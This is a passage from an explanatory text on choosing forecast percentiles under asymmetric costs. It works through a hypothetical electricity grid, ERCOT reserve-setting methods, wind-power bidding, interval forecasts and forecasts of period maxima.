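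The best percentile to report can also be below the median, when over-forecasting costs more than under-forecasting. Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim (2017), in *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions*, forecast what leased cars will sell for when the lease ends. If the forecast is too high, the leasing company has charged too little and loses money on the sale. If it is too low, the monthly rate was higher than necessary and some customers went elsewhere. The company can find the loss on a sale in its accounts, but it has to guess how many customers it lost. Dress and colleagues assumed that overestimating was twice as costly, which makes the cost-optimal level 1/3, or about the 33rd percentile. Using that ratio in the forecasts cut the cost of errors by about 8% compared with the best conventional model, and higher ratios gave larger savings.

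Building the cost ratio into the model during estimation worked better than reducing a finished forecast by a fixed percentage. This is probably because a fixed markdown lowers every car's forecast by the same percentage, while the gap between the median and a lower quantile should be larger for a car whose price is hard to predict. The 8% figure depends on an assumed cost ratio and on costs in arbitrary units, so it is evidence that asymmetry matters for this kind of forecast, but weak evidence of how much money a leasing company would save.

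### Service targets

Many organisations set a target instead of estimating the costs, such as "no shortage on at least 90% of evenings". The control room then reports the percentile that matches the target, here the 90th. This method is simple, and people may well agree on how often they will tolerate a power cut even if they can't agree on what one costs.

Arrow and colleagues objected to earlier work that started from such a probability, because choosing one depends on an unstated view of the damage. But they didn't reject targets. They recommended working out the probability that a cost estimate implies and asking whether it seems reasonable, since organisations that are not purely commercial can estimate the damage only roughly. A target can also be checked by working out the cost ratio it implies. If a committee set the 90% target, somebody should ask whether a missing megawatt really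 costs about nine times as much as a spare one.

A target translates directly into a percentile only if it sets the share of evenings on which demand must be met. "Meet demand on 97% of evenings" is such a target. On the invented grid, only the largest of the twenty samples satisfies it, so the control room must prepare for 140 MW. "Meet 97% of demand" sounds similar but allows an average shortage of 3% of 105.05 MW, or about 3.15 MW, so 111 MW is enough. The difference is 29 MW of capacity every evening.

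### The price of a wrong ratio

Cost estimates are rough, so it helps to know how much an error in them raises the average cost. In the table below, the control room chooses its number using an assumed ratio of the two costs. The last two columns give the average cost if a spare megawatt costs 1 and a missing one actually costs 4 or 9.

| Assumed ratio | Number reported (MW) | Average cost if the true ratio is 4 | Average cost if the true ratio is 9 |
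|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 29.20 | 62.45 |
| 2 | 107 | 22.95 | 43.95 |
| 3 | 109 | 21.95 | 39.95 |
| 4 | 112 | 21.20 | 35.45 |
| 9 | 121 | 22.45 | 28.95 |
| 19 | 128 | 25.95 | 28.95 |
| 99 | 140 | 34.95 | 34.95 |

When the true cost ratio is 4, using any ratio from 3 to 9 keeps the cost within 6% of its minimum, while assuming equal costs adds 38%. The cost changes little near the minimum because adding a megawatt to the forecast there raises the expected cost of over-forecasting by about as much as it lowers the expected cost of under-forecasting. A rough estimate of the ratio therefore captures most of the benefit, and weeks spent refining it from 4 to 4.5 would be wasted.

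Underestimating the cost of a shortfall is the more expensive mistake here. If shortfalls cost 9 and the control room reports 112 MW, it pays 35.45 on average instead of 28.95, which is 22% too much. If they cost 4 and it reports 121 MW, it pays only 6% too much. That favours the higher number when 4 and 9 both seem possible, but aiming high is not always better, because at a true ratio of 4, assuming 19 is more expensive than assuming 2.

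A control room that can't decide between several values of cu can average them, because the expected cost of under-forecasting is proportional to cu. If 4 and 9 are equally likely, the average is 6.5, the level is 6.5 / 7.5 = 0.87, and the number to report is the eighteenth sample, 121 MW. Averaging works only if the cost per megawatt is unrelated to the load. That is doubtful for electricity, since emergency power tends to be most expensive on the evenings when everyone is short. If the cost does vary with the load, the control room has to assign each sample its own price and calculate the costs sample by sample.

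### Averaging the cost over the samples

The control room can also use that calculation when costs don't fit the formula. It calculates the average cost over the twenty samples for each number it could choose, then picks the number with the lowest average. Operations researchers call this sample average approximation. When costs are proportional to the error and every number is available, this method gives the same percentile as the formula. A spreadsheet with one row per sample and one column per candidate number is enough.

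Suppose suppliers sell capacity only in blocks of 15 MW, so the control room can buy 105 or 120 MW but nothing between. It should buy 120 MW, or eight blocks, even though the best unrestricted number, 112 MW, is closer to 105. The average cost is 22.20 at 120 MW and 24.45 at 105 MW, because it rises more steeply below the best number than above it. A ninth block would raise the average cost to 31.20. For goods sold singly, *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the matching rule of stopping at the smallest quantity where one more unit no longer lowers the expected cost.

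If capacity is again available in any amount, but every shortage carries a fixed penalty of 60 whatever its size, the penalty adds 60 times the chance of a shortage to the average cost. A regulator might impose such a penalty for each evening with a shortage.

| Number reported (MW) | Proportional costs | Chance of a shortage | Total average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 21.20 | 20% | 33.20 |
| 116 | 21.20 | 15% | 30.20 |
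| 121 | 22.45 | 10% | 28.45 |
| 128 | 25.95 | 5% | 28.95 |
| 140 | 34.95 | 0% | 34.95 |

The best number moves from 112 to 121 MW. Any penalty between 25 and 70 would have the same effect. With a fixed penalty, the average cost has more than one low point. It rises from 30.20 at 116 MW to almost 31.45 just below 121, then drops by 3 at 121 because the eighteenth sample no longer counts as a shortage. Someone who raised the number step by step and stopped when the cost first increased would settle on 116, so it is necessary to check every candidate.

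The sudden drop is an artefact of having only twenty samples, since nothing special happens at exactly 121 MW on a real grid. In the version that Arrow and colleagues derived for a smooth distribution, one more unit of stock is worthwhile while its cost is below

A × f(x) + B × P(Y above x),

where A is the fixed penalty, B is the benefit per unit of demand met, including any penalty avoided, and f(x) is the probability density at x, meaning how much probability lies close to x. The fixed penalty matters only where one more unit might make the difference between a small shortage and none. For a normal distribution and a fixed penalty alone, they calculated that a penalty of 100 times the cost of one more unit implies a 0.3% chance of running out, and a penalty of 10 times implies about 5%. (These figures take one standard deviation of demand as the unit.)

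Fixed penalties also limit what a reader can infer from a percentile. On the invented grid, 121 MW is the best number to report both when a missing megawatt costs 9 with no fixed penalty and when it costs 4 with a fixed penalty of 60. Similarly, Arrow and colleagues found that a stock three standard deviations above average demand is right for a benefit of 740 times the unit cost on each unit supplied, for a fixed penalty of 228 times the unit cost, or for any mixture on the straight line between those two cases. A reader can therefore safely infer a cost ratio of 9 or 19 from a reported percentile only when costs are proportional to the error.

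The lowest average cost slightly underestimates what the control room will pay, because it is calculated from the same samples used to choose the number. Siegel and Wagner show that this bias can reverse a decision. In their example, a seller with ten past demand figures estimates a profit of $4,253 from ordering once and $4,100 with an emergency supply, so the seller turns the emergency supply down. Under the true demand distribution, the emergency supply is more profitable, at $5,041 compared with $4,670. Correcting for the bias changes the estimates to $4,088 with the emergency supply and $3,947 without it, which leads to the right choice. In another of their examples, correcting the order quantity itself hardly changed the profit. The number to report is usually more reliable than its estimated cost, and that cost matters most when someone uses it to compare two arrangements.

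### Squared and exponential costs

The cost of an error sometimes grows faster than its size. A shortage of 5 MW may mean buying a little power from a neighbouring grid, while one of 30 MW may mean cutting off a district. One way to represent this is to square the errors and keep a different weight for each side, so that a shortage costs cu × (y − x)² and a surplus costs co × (x − y)². The best number to report is then an expectile, the squared-error counterpart of a quantile. Newey and Powell (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, developed the estimation method and found it much simpler to calculate than quantile regression.

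A quantile balances the chances of a shortage and a surplus, and an expectile balances their average sizes:

cu × average shortage = co × average surplus.

With weights of 4 and 1, the expectile of the peak-hour samples is 113 MW, which is almost the same as the 80th percentile, but only by coincidence in these samples. At 113 MW, the average surplus is 10.60 MW, exactly four times the average shortage of 2.65 MW. With weights of 9 and 1, the expectile is about 118.5 MW, lower than the 90th percentile of 121 MW. Squaring the errors penalizes large surpluses as well as large shortages, so it doesn't always raise the forecast above the percentile.

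Expectiles also depend on how far the most extreme samples are from the rest. If the largest sample were 180 MW instead of 140, the 80th percentile would still be 112, but the 4-to-1 expectile would rise from 113 to about 118. This is an advantage if the model's most extreme samples are realistic and a drawback if they aren't.

Linear-exponential costs treat the two sides even more differently. Shortages become expensive exponentially, while large surpluses cost roughly in proportion to their size. In the form that Dress and colleagues use, with e for the outcome minus the forecast, the cost is

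b × (exp(a × e) − a × e − 1).

The best number depends strongly on a but not on the scale b. With a = 0.1 per megawatt, a shortage costs 1.4 times as much as an equal surplus at 5 MW, 3.9 times as much at 20 MW, and 16 times as much at 40 MW. The best number is the logarithm of the average of exp(a × y), divided by a, which gives 116.4 MW for the peak-hour samples. The 140 MW sample contributes more than half of that average, and if it had been 150 MW, the best number would have been 122.9 MW. Halving a to 0.05 lowers the original 116.4 MW to 110.1 MW, and few control room operators could say which value of a describes their costs better.

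Dress and colleagues point out another weakness of these cost functions: they have no upper limit, but the loss on a leasing contract does. Losses from a grid shortage are limited too. Once a whole district has lost power, a slightly larger shortage adds little to the cost. It is often easier to write down what happens at shortages of 5, 15 and 30 MW, estimate the cost of each, and average those costs over the samples than to find a curve that fits.

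### Aversion to rare large losses

Minimizing the average cost makes sense for a decision that the control room repeats every day, since good and bad evenings even out over a year, but it makes less sense if one very bad evening could bankrupt the company. One alternative is to minimize the average cost of the worst cases, for instance the worst 10%, which with twenty samples means the two with the highest costs.

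Suppose under-forecasting costs 4 per megawatt and over-forecasting costs 1. If the forecast is 112 MW, the two worst samples are 128 and 140 MW, which cost 64 and 112, or 88 on average. Among whole-megawatt forecasts, 130 MW has the lowest average cost over its two worst samples.

| Number reported (MW) | Average cost | Average cost of the two worst samples |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 21.20 | 88.0 |
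| 121 | 22.45 | 54.5 |
| 130 | 27.45 | 41.0 |

Going from 112 to 121 MW adds 6% to the average cost and cuts the cost of a bad evening by 38%. The next 9 MW add another 22% to the average cost and cut the cost of a bad evening by less. Above 130 MW, extra capacity no longer helps, because the worst evenings are mostly quiet ones on which the control room has paid for 40 MW or more that nobody used.

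The figures in the last column rest on two samples, and past results are a poor guide to whether such figures are right. Gneiting proves that no error measure is strictly consistent for the average of a distribution's upper tail, which banks widely use and call conditional value-at-risk. Two forecasts of this tail average therefore can't be ranked by their average error the way two forecasts of the 90th percentile can.

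Caution can also enter the calculation twice. A manager asked what a missing megawatt costs may answer 9 when the figure estimated from the accounts is 4, because the 9 already includes a fear of the worst evenings. Minimizing the worst cases as well is like adding a second margin to a forecast that already has one. It is safer to use the figure from the accounts, calculate the forecast with the lowest average cost, and then show the manager how much each further step up would cost on an average evening and save on a bad one.

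## Different percentiles for peaks, troughs and the two ends of a range

A control room that reports the 80th percentile at the evening peak may need a low percentile a few hours later, when a spare megawatt can cost more than a missing one. Reporting high percentiles at peaks and low ones at troughs often works, but only because shortages tend to cost more than surpluses at peaks and less at troughs. Where costs don't follow this pattern, applying the rule can be much more expensive than ignoring it.

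### Which error costs more

At the evening peak, most of the invented grid's stations are already running, so the control room has to buy any missing power at emergency prices. In the middle of the night, the stations still running may be close to the lowest output at which they can operate. If the load then turns out lower than forecast, the control room has to pay a neighbouring grid to take the surplus, or shut down a station that it needs again at breakfast. If the load turns out higher, it only has to turn a station up. Suppose that a spare megawatt at night costs 3 and a missing one costs 1. The cost-optimal level is then

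τ = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25,

and the 25th percentile of the trough-hour samples is the fifth, 50 MW. The average surplus there is 1.0 MW and the average shortage is 6.4 MW, so the average cost is 3 × 1.0 + 1 × 6.4 = 9.4. At the median of 55 MW, the surplus averages 2.75 MW and the shortage 3.15 MW, which costs 11.4.

On a night when several stations are closed for repairs and the idle ones need hours to start, a missing megawatt might cost 4 and a spare one 1, as at the evening peak. The number to report is then the 80th percentile, 61 MW, which has an average cost of 10.1. Staying at 50 MW because it is a trough would raise the average cost to 26.6.

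Call centres have the same problem with staff instead of power stations. In *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2018) forecast daily calls to two banks and an Italian energy company, which averaged about 31,000 a day. Staff account for 60–70% of a call centre's operating budget, so a forecast that is too high is expensive, while one that is too low means poor service. Which error is worse depends on the manager's preferences. The researchers combined the forecasts of several models in different ways, including taking the highest, for a manager averse to under-staffing, and the lowest, for one who wants to save on labour and has no service agreement to honour. The highest of several forecasts isn't a percentile with a known level, but it errs in the same direction as a high one. The energy company's call centre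 is busiest on Mondays, and for a busy Monday the first manager would choose a number on the high side of the forecast and the second a number on the low side.

Whether to report a high or low percentile also depends on the quantity being forecast. Power runs short when load is above its forecast or wind output is below its forecast, so operators who want to avoid shortages need a high percentile of load and a low percentile of wind output. If the load and wind teams were both told to report the 80th percentile to be safe, the load forecast would protect against shortages, but the wind forecast would make them more likely. Forecasting net load, which is load minus wind and solar output, avoids this problem because a higher percentile of net load always gives more protection against a shortage.

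### A level for each hour

If the costs change during the day, so should the level:

τ(t) = cu(t) / (cu(t) + co(t)),

where cu(t) and co(t) are the under-forecast and over-forecast costs at hour t. The table below compares this with using one percentile all day. It keeps the costs of 4 for a missing megawatt and 1 for a spare one at the peak, and 1 and 3 at the trough.

| Percentile used | Peak hour (MW) | Trough hour (MW) | Average cost, peak | Average cost, trough | Total |
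|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th in both hours | 96 | 50 | 40.45 | 9.40 | 49.85 |
| Median in both hours | 101 | 55 | 29.20 | 11.40 | 40.60 |
| 65th in both hours | 105 | 58 | 24.45 | 15.00 | 39.45 |
| 80th in both hours | 112 | 61 | 21.20 | 20.40 | 41.60 |
| 80th at the peak, 25th at the trough | 112 | 50 | 21.20 | 9.40 | 30.60 |

The 65th is the best single percentile, but using it all day still costs 29% more than choosing a percentile separately for each hour. Using the 80th percentile all day is slightly worse than using the median.

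The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has set percentiles by time of day to decide how much "non-spinning" reserve to buy. This reserve must be available within 30 minutes. *Recommendation regarding 2025 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirements* (England, 2025) describes how ERCOT chose the amount for 2025. For each month, ERCOT took the errors of its net-load forecasts in the same month of the previous three years, grouped them into four-hour blocks, and picked a percentile for each block. In most hours, it used the forecasts available six hours ahead.

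| Hours | Percentile of forecast error | Implied cost of a missing megawatt relative to a spare one |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00–02:00, and until 06:00 outside winter | 68th | 2.1 |
| Other hours, lowest ramp risk | 75th | 3 |
| Other hours, highest ramp risk | 95th | 19 |

The last column is calculated as τ / (1 − τ), which assumes proportional costs. ERCOT itself set the percentiles by ramp risk, the change in net load over an hour divided by the season's highest net load. The highest percentiles therefore went to the hours when net load changes fastest, such as when demand rises as solar output falls, which are not necessarily the hours of highest load. At night the percentile was lower but still well above the median, so ERCOT was treating a shortage as the worse error even at the trough. ERCOT (2022) had been more cautious about off-peak hours, setting them at the 75th percentile, which implies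 a cost ratio of 3.

### A list of settings

The hourly numbers are best read as a list of settings, one for each hour. Joined into a curve, they look like a forecast of the day, but there may be no sample path that resembles it. If the costs on the invented grid switched at 06:00 from 1 and 3 to 4 and 1 while the samples stayed as they are in the trough hour, the setting would jump from 50 to 61 MW. An engineer who took the curve for a load forecast would prepare for an 11 MW surge that the model did not predict.

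As with the daily medians of pasta sales, the settings must not be added up, and a percentile of the total has to come from the sample paths. The peak and trough settings of 112 and 50 MW sum to 162 MW, but the percentile of that sum depends on how the two hours go together. If the busiest evening follows the busiest night, the second busiest follows the second busiest, and so on, then 60% of the twenty totals are at or below 162 MW. If the busiest evening follows the quietest night, and the rest are paired the same way, 80% are. (The 80th percentile for the peak hour isn't the 80th percentile of the day's highest load either, since the highest load can come in a different hour.)

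ERCOT's 2025 method took a percentile of forecast error, subtracted the average amount of another reserve, and added the 75th percentile of the capacity lost to sudden breakdowns. Large forecast errors and many breakdowns don't always coincide, so the sum of two high percentiles usually covers a larger share of cases than either percentile suggests. The two percentiles alone aren't enough to work out how much larger.

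Choosing each hour's percentile separately also requires that the hourly decisions can be made separately. If a power station must run for at least six hours, or a battery's charge can be sold only once, a decision in one hour limits the choices in others. The control room then has to calculate the average cost of whole schedules over the sample paths.

### Bids for wind power

A wind farm that sells its output a day ahead chooses a percentile too, and here the market sets the two costs. Many markets have used two-price settlement, in which a producer who delivers less than promised buys the missing energy at one price and a producer who delivers more sells the surplus at another. Let F be the day-ahead price, U the price of missing energy and D the price for surplus energy, with U above F and D below it. Each megawatt-hour promised but not produced costs U − F. Each one produced but not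 promised costs F − D, because the farm could have sold it at the better price. The best offer is therefore the quantile of wind output at level

τ = (F − D) / (U − D).

Suppose a wind farm sells power at €50 per megawatt-hour, pays €80 for each megawatt-hour it falls short and gets €40 for each surplus one. It loses €30 on each missing megawatt-hour and €10 on each surplus one, so it should promise the 25th percentile of its forecast output, since 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25. At these prices the same percentile applies on calm days and on the windiest day of the year, so the farm should promise less than its median forecast even when output is at its peak.

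According to *Online Decision Making for Trading Wind Energy* (2022), Bremnes first proposed bidding a quantile in 2004, and Pinson and colleagues showed in 2007 that the problem is a newsvendor problem. The 2007 paper, *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, found that a producer can earn more with forecasts that include their uncertainty than with single-number forecasts. The newsvendor approach requires that the producer care only about average revenue and be too small to move the price, according to *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025). Because the penalties U and D are unknown when the farm bids, it has to use their expected values, which are hard to predict.

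The rule fails under one-price settlement, which *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2025) describes as the prevalent scheme in Europe. Under this scheme, missing and surplus energy have the same price, B. A shortfall costs B − F per megawatt-hour and a surplus costs F − B, so whenever one is a cost, the other is an equal gain. Because the two sum to zero, the formula for τ would divide by zero. Expected revenue changes linearly with the size of the offer, so the farm earns most on average by offering its entire capacity when it expects F to be above B and nothing when it expects the reverse, regardless of the wind forecast.

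Bruninx and colleagues tested this all-or-nothing strategy on an offshore wind farm in the North Sea with Belgian market data from the first half of 2024. A farm of that size can change the balancing price by its own bids, and once the researchers included this effect, the strategy lost money in the long run. They then limited the average squared imbalance. The best bid becomes the mean forecast plus or minus

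√(permitted average squared imbalance − variance of the forecast).

For a farm with a mean forecast of 40 MW, a variance of 400 and a limit of 625, the permitted deviation is √(625 − 400) = 15 MW, so it would offer either 55 or 25 MW. Bids limited in this way earned significantly more than offering the mean. However, the researchers used actual prices instead of price forecasts, so the strategy's profits are an upper bound.

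Before choosing a percentile, a user can check that over-forecasting and under-forecasting both cost money. If either one brings in money, the user is speculating on a price, and the forecast distribution of the quantity won't determine which percentile to report.

### A range with unequal tails

Some decisions need two numbers. Suppose that the control room pays flexible stations to follow the load anywhere between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Each megawatt of width costs 1. Each megawatt by which the load falls below the range costs a, because somebody has to be paid to take the surplus. Each megawatt by which it rises above the range costs b for emergency power. The total cost is

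(u − l) + a × (megawatts below l) + b × (megawatts above u).

The control room can choose the two bounds separately. Raising the lower bound l by 1 MW narrows the range, which reduces the loss by 1, but it adds a to the loss whenever the load Y is below the bound. The expected loss falls as long as a × P(Y < l) is less than 1, so the control room should raise the bound until the probability of a load below it reaches 1/a. By the same argument, it should lower the upper bound until the probability of a load above it reaches 1/b. The lower bound is therefore the quantile at level 1/a, and the upper bound is the quantile at level 1 − 1/b.

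With a = 5 and b = 20, the levels are 0.20 and 0.95. For the peak hour, these correspond to the fourth and nineteenth samples, which give a range from 95 to 128 MW. The control room accepts a 20% chance of a load below the range but only a 5% chance of one above it, because a miss above is four times as expensive as a miss below.

This works only if the lower level is no higher than the upper one, which requires 1/a + 1/b to be at most 1. If a and b are both 1.5, the formulas put the lower bound at the 67th percentile, 107 MW, and the upper bound at the 33rd, 98 MW, which is not a valid range. Widening a range then costs more than the misses it prevents, so the lowest-cost choice is a single number at level b / (a + b), which in this case is the median.

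The result goes back to Winkler's *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Interval Estimation* (1972). *Trading Bias for Precision* (Rice, Lumley and Szpiro, 2008) explains that Winkler based the loss on treating the two ends of the interval as an over-estimate and an under-estimate. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives the version with separate penalties for the two sides and calls it the most commonly used measure of loss for interval forecasts.

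Most published ranges are equal-tailed, with the same probability on each side. An 80% equal-tailed range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it is best for somebody whose penalty is 10 on either side. A 90% range implies a penalty of 20, and a 95% range a penalty of 40. Anybody who asks for a 95% range out of habit is acting as if missing by one megawatt on either side were as bad as 40 megawatts of extra width.

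### Equal-tailed and shortest ranges

People also often ask for the shortest range with a given coverage. The three ranges below each contain sixteen of the twenty peak-hour samples. The average cost again uses a = 5 and b = 20.

| Range | Bounds (MW) | Width (MW) | Samples below | Samples above | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the costs | 95–128 | 33 | 3 | 1 | 48.25 |
| Equal-tailed | 93–121 | 28 | 2 | 2 | 55.75 |
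| Shortest | 88–112 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 81.00 |

The shortest range is 9 MW narrower than the cost-based one but costs two-thirds more. Leaving out the high samples narrows the range most because they are far apart, but they are also the samples the control room most needs to cover. In the trough hour, the samples are nearly symmetrical, and the equal-tailed range, from 47 to 64 MW, is one of two that tie for the shortest with sixteen samples, at 17 MW wide. The choice between equal-tailed and shortest ranges therefore matters most for lopsided forecasts.

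The shortest range is the right one when every miss carries the same penalty, however large the miss. The three ranges in the table each leave out four samples, so they would then have the same expected penalty, and the narrowest would be best. Rice and colleagues find such a penalty implausible in most scientific work, where being closer to the truth is usually better, but they mention drug licensing and legal judgments as fields where a yes-or-no decision may make the exact value irrelevant afterwards. Electricity forecasting is more like most scientific work, because a control room would much rather miss by 1 MW than by 28 MW.

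The shortest range can also change when the forecaster changes the scale. In the trough hour, the ranges 47–64 and 49–66 MW are equally short, but the second is shorter on a logarithmic scale and the first is shorter when load is squared. Percentile bounds, like the median, don't have this problem.

Rewarding a forecaster for honestly reporting the shortest range is also difficult. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove that no error measure is strictly consistent for the shortest range in many practically relevant families of distributions. The question was still open for some families, including mixtures of normal distributions, when they wrote. For an equal-tailed range, the total cost given above works as a score if both penalties are set to 2 divided by the probability left outside the range. Brehmer and Gneiting call this the Winkler interval score and show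 that it is essentially the only score that treats both sides alike and doesn't change when every value shifts by the same amount. A range with unequal tails can also be scored, using its own a and b, but no score for it can treat the two sides alike.

The score can give odd rankings if the forecaster and the person judging the range have different types of range in mind. Askanazi and colleagues construct a case with a quantity between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0. One forecaster reports the shortest 75% range, which is 0.13 wide and has a true coverage of exactly 75%. Another aims for the equal-tailed range but places both ends too high, giving a range that is 0.19 wide and covers only 70%. The equal-tailed score, where lower is better, is about 0.29 for the first and 0.26 for the second, so the wider and less reliable range ranks higher. Askanazi and colleagues take such problems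 as a reason to give up ranges in favour of full distributions. A user who needs two numbers can instead ask for specific percentiles, such as the 20th and 95th, because many different ranges fit a request for "a 75% range".

As with a single number, several bounds can be equally good. Any upper bound from 128 to 140 MW has the same average cost, so the control room could choose 140 MW and cover the last sample without raising the average cost. Brehmer and Gneiting give a similar example with a count that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four different ranges qualify as the equal-tailed 80% range, and they cover between 80% and 100% of outcomes. All four have the same expected score, so someone who wants the range with the highest coverage has to ask for it.

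### Upward and downward reserves in Texas

Grid operators buy a range of this kind when they pay power stations to stand ready to raise or lower their output. ERCOT calls the fastest-acting version "regulation" and buys the upward and downward amounts separately. As England describes it, the upward amount starts from the 95th percentile of positive net-load forecast errors in the same month of the previous two years, and the downward amount from the 95th percentile of negative ones. This wording suggests that each percentile is taken from errors of one sign only. If so, and if positive and negative errors are equally common, about 2.5% of all errors fall beyond each end and the range covers about 95%. If each percentile is taken from all errors, the range covers about 90%. A label for such a range should specify which errors the percentile is taken from.

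The draft rules for 2026, which ERCOT (2025) published in August 2025, kept the 95th percentile. Even so, Mago (2025), in *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement*, reports that average upward regulation would rise by 81 MW, or 18.3%, and downward regulation by 39 MW, or 9.5%, because forecast errors within the hour had grown. Using the same percentile in both directions is reasonable if running short and having too much are about equally costly at this time scale. England estimates neither cost, so it is hard to tell whether they are.

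Mago proposed replacing the percentiles assigned to ERCOT's slower reserves with a simulation that draws forecast errors and breakdowns together, so that separate percentiles don't have to be added up. The simulation finds the amount that keeps the risk of reserves falling below a threshold to once in ten years. The threshold is 3,000 MW or the combined requirement for ERCOT's fastest reserves, whichever is higher. The proposal shifts reserves from safe hours to risky ones and keeps the average close to that of 2025.

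Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market, accepted the simulation but objected to its settings. It calculated that ERCOT would buy an average of 5.1 GW of these reserves under the proposal, when 2.1 GW would be enough to keep the annual chance of cutting customers off to 10%. It found that about 2 GW of the difference would not improve reliability. Much of the dispute is about which event should count as a shortage. ERCOT wants to avoid a "Watch", an alert that reserves are running low, while the monitor wants to avoid power cuts. The monitor attributed 1.0 GW of the difference to that choice, 1.2 GW to ERCOT's use of forecast errors six hours ahead, and 624 MW to a requirement that batteries be able to deliver for four hours.

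The two sides also disagree about the cost of a surplus. Large consumers and the monitor argue that too much reserve costs more than its purchase price, because it holds down electricity prices during scarcity, which discourages investment in new power stations. If they are right, the cost of over-forecasting is higher than the reserve bill, and the best level is lower. ERCOT replied that looking only three hours ahead would force it to order more stations to run outside the market, which is a cost of having too little reserve. It also said that counting power cuts instead of alerts would lower the requirement in only about 1% of hours, because in the rest the need to restore its fastest reserves already sets the amount.

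The 3 GW gap between the monitor and ERCOT only partly reflects different preferences, because their models produce different amounts even with the same settings. The monitor proposed a compromise of 2.84 GW and asked ERCOT to run its own model with the monitor's settings, so that the board could see how each choice changes the amount in megawatts.

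## Forecasting the highest or lowest value over a period

Some decisions must hold for a whole day. If the control room must choose this evening which power stations will run tomorrow, and no others can start in time to help, it will be short if load exceeds those stations' output in any hour. It therefore needs a percentile of the day's maximum load. It also needs a percentile of the minimum to decide how far the running stations must be able to turn down, and a percentile of the total to order fuel. The maximum matters for local networks too. Gilbert, Browell and Stephen (2022) point out in *Probabilistic load forecasting for the low voltage network* that peak demand usually limits what a distribution network can carry, because every cable and transformer has a maximum power.

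Percentiles chosen hour by hour don't provide any of these numbers, however well they fit each hour's costs.

### Five paths over three hours

Suppose that a model for a very small grid returns five sample paths for the next three hours, in MW.

| Path | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Highest | Lowest | Total (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 35 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 |
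| C | 11 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 38 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Median | 11 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 35 |

As with the fortnightly pasta order, the forecaster computes the quantity on each path first and then takes the percentile. The highest values on the five paths are 10, 12, 14, 15 and 16 MW, so the median of the maximum is 14 MW. The median of the minimum is 10 MW. Taking the hourly medians first would give 11 MW in every hour, and therefore a highest load of 11 MW, which four of the five paths exceed. The hourly medians also add up to 33 MWh, which four of the five totals exceed.

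Higher percentiles have the same problem. The 80th percentile is 12 MW in every hour, but three of the five paths exceed 12 MW at some point, so preparing for 12 MW leaves a 60% chance of a shortage during the period, not 20%. The 80th percentile of the maximum is 15 MW.

As with the sum of the peak and trough settings, the error depends on how the values in different hours vary together. The table compares the five paths with two other ways of combining the same hourly values. One matches them by rank, so that high values occur together, and the other treats the hours as independent.

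| How the hours combine | Median highest (MW) | Median lowest (MW) | Median total (MWh) | Chance of exceeding 12 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High values together | 11 | 11 | 33 | 20% |
| Independently | 12 | 10 | 34 | 49% |
| As in the five paths | 14 | 10 | 35 | 60% |

A model that outputs only hourly quantiles would give the same forecast in all three cases.

Hourly distributions are enough for a decision about a whole period when costs add up hour by hour, but paths are necessary when the cost depends on the worst hour or on whether there is a shortage in any hour. Suppose the control room buys one level of capacity for all three hours at 1 per megawatt, and pays 2 for each missing megawatt in each hour. Another megawatt is worth buying as long as the expected number of hours in which load exceeds the capacity already bought is above one half. That expected number is the sum of three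 hourly probabilities, so the pairing doesn't matter, and the best capacity is 14 MW in every row of the table. If the supplier of emergency power instead charges 2 per missing megawatt in the worst hour only, the best capacity is the median of the highest load, which is 11, 12 or 14 MW depending on the pairing.

### Hourly guarantees over a whole day

If each hour has a 90% chance of staying within its bound and the hours are independent, the chance that all 24 hours of a day do so is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. To raise that chance to 90%, each hour's bound would have to be set at about the 99.6th percentile, since 0.9^(1/24) ≈ 0.996.

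| Independent hours | Chance that at least one exceeds its 90th percentile | Hourly percentile needed for a 90% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90th |
| 3 | 27% | 96.5th |
| 24 | 92% | 99.6th |
| 168 (a week) | almost 100% | 99.94th |

If the hours are perfectly dependent, so that a day is high in every hour or in none, the chance that at least one hour exceeds its bound stays at 10%, and the 90th percentile is enough for any period. Electricity load is usually between perfect dependence and independence, since a cold day raises the load in most hours but not all by the same amount. The chance can also be higher than under independence. If high hours rarely occur together, as in the five paths, at least one of the 24 could exceed its bound every day.

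An hour-by-hour 90% band is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the value at any given hour, while a 90% band for the whole period is meant to have a 90% chance of containing every value in the period. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first kind with a manufacturer who watches a furnace minute by minute and needs to know whether the current temperature is unusual. It illustrates the second with a dam manager who schedules releases for a week and needs the river to stay inside the band throughout.

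Perez-Diaz and colleagues use sample paths to build a band for the whole period. For each hour, they take the median and a measure of typical spread, such as the median distance of the samples from that median. For each path, they find the largest deviation from the hourly median, measured in multiples of that hour's spread. They then take the required percentile of these largest deviations and draw the band that many spreads above and below each hour's median.

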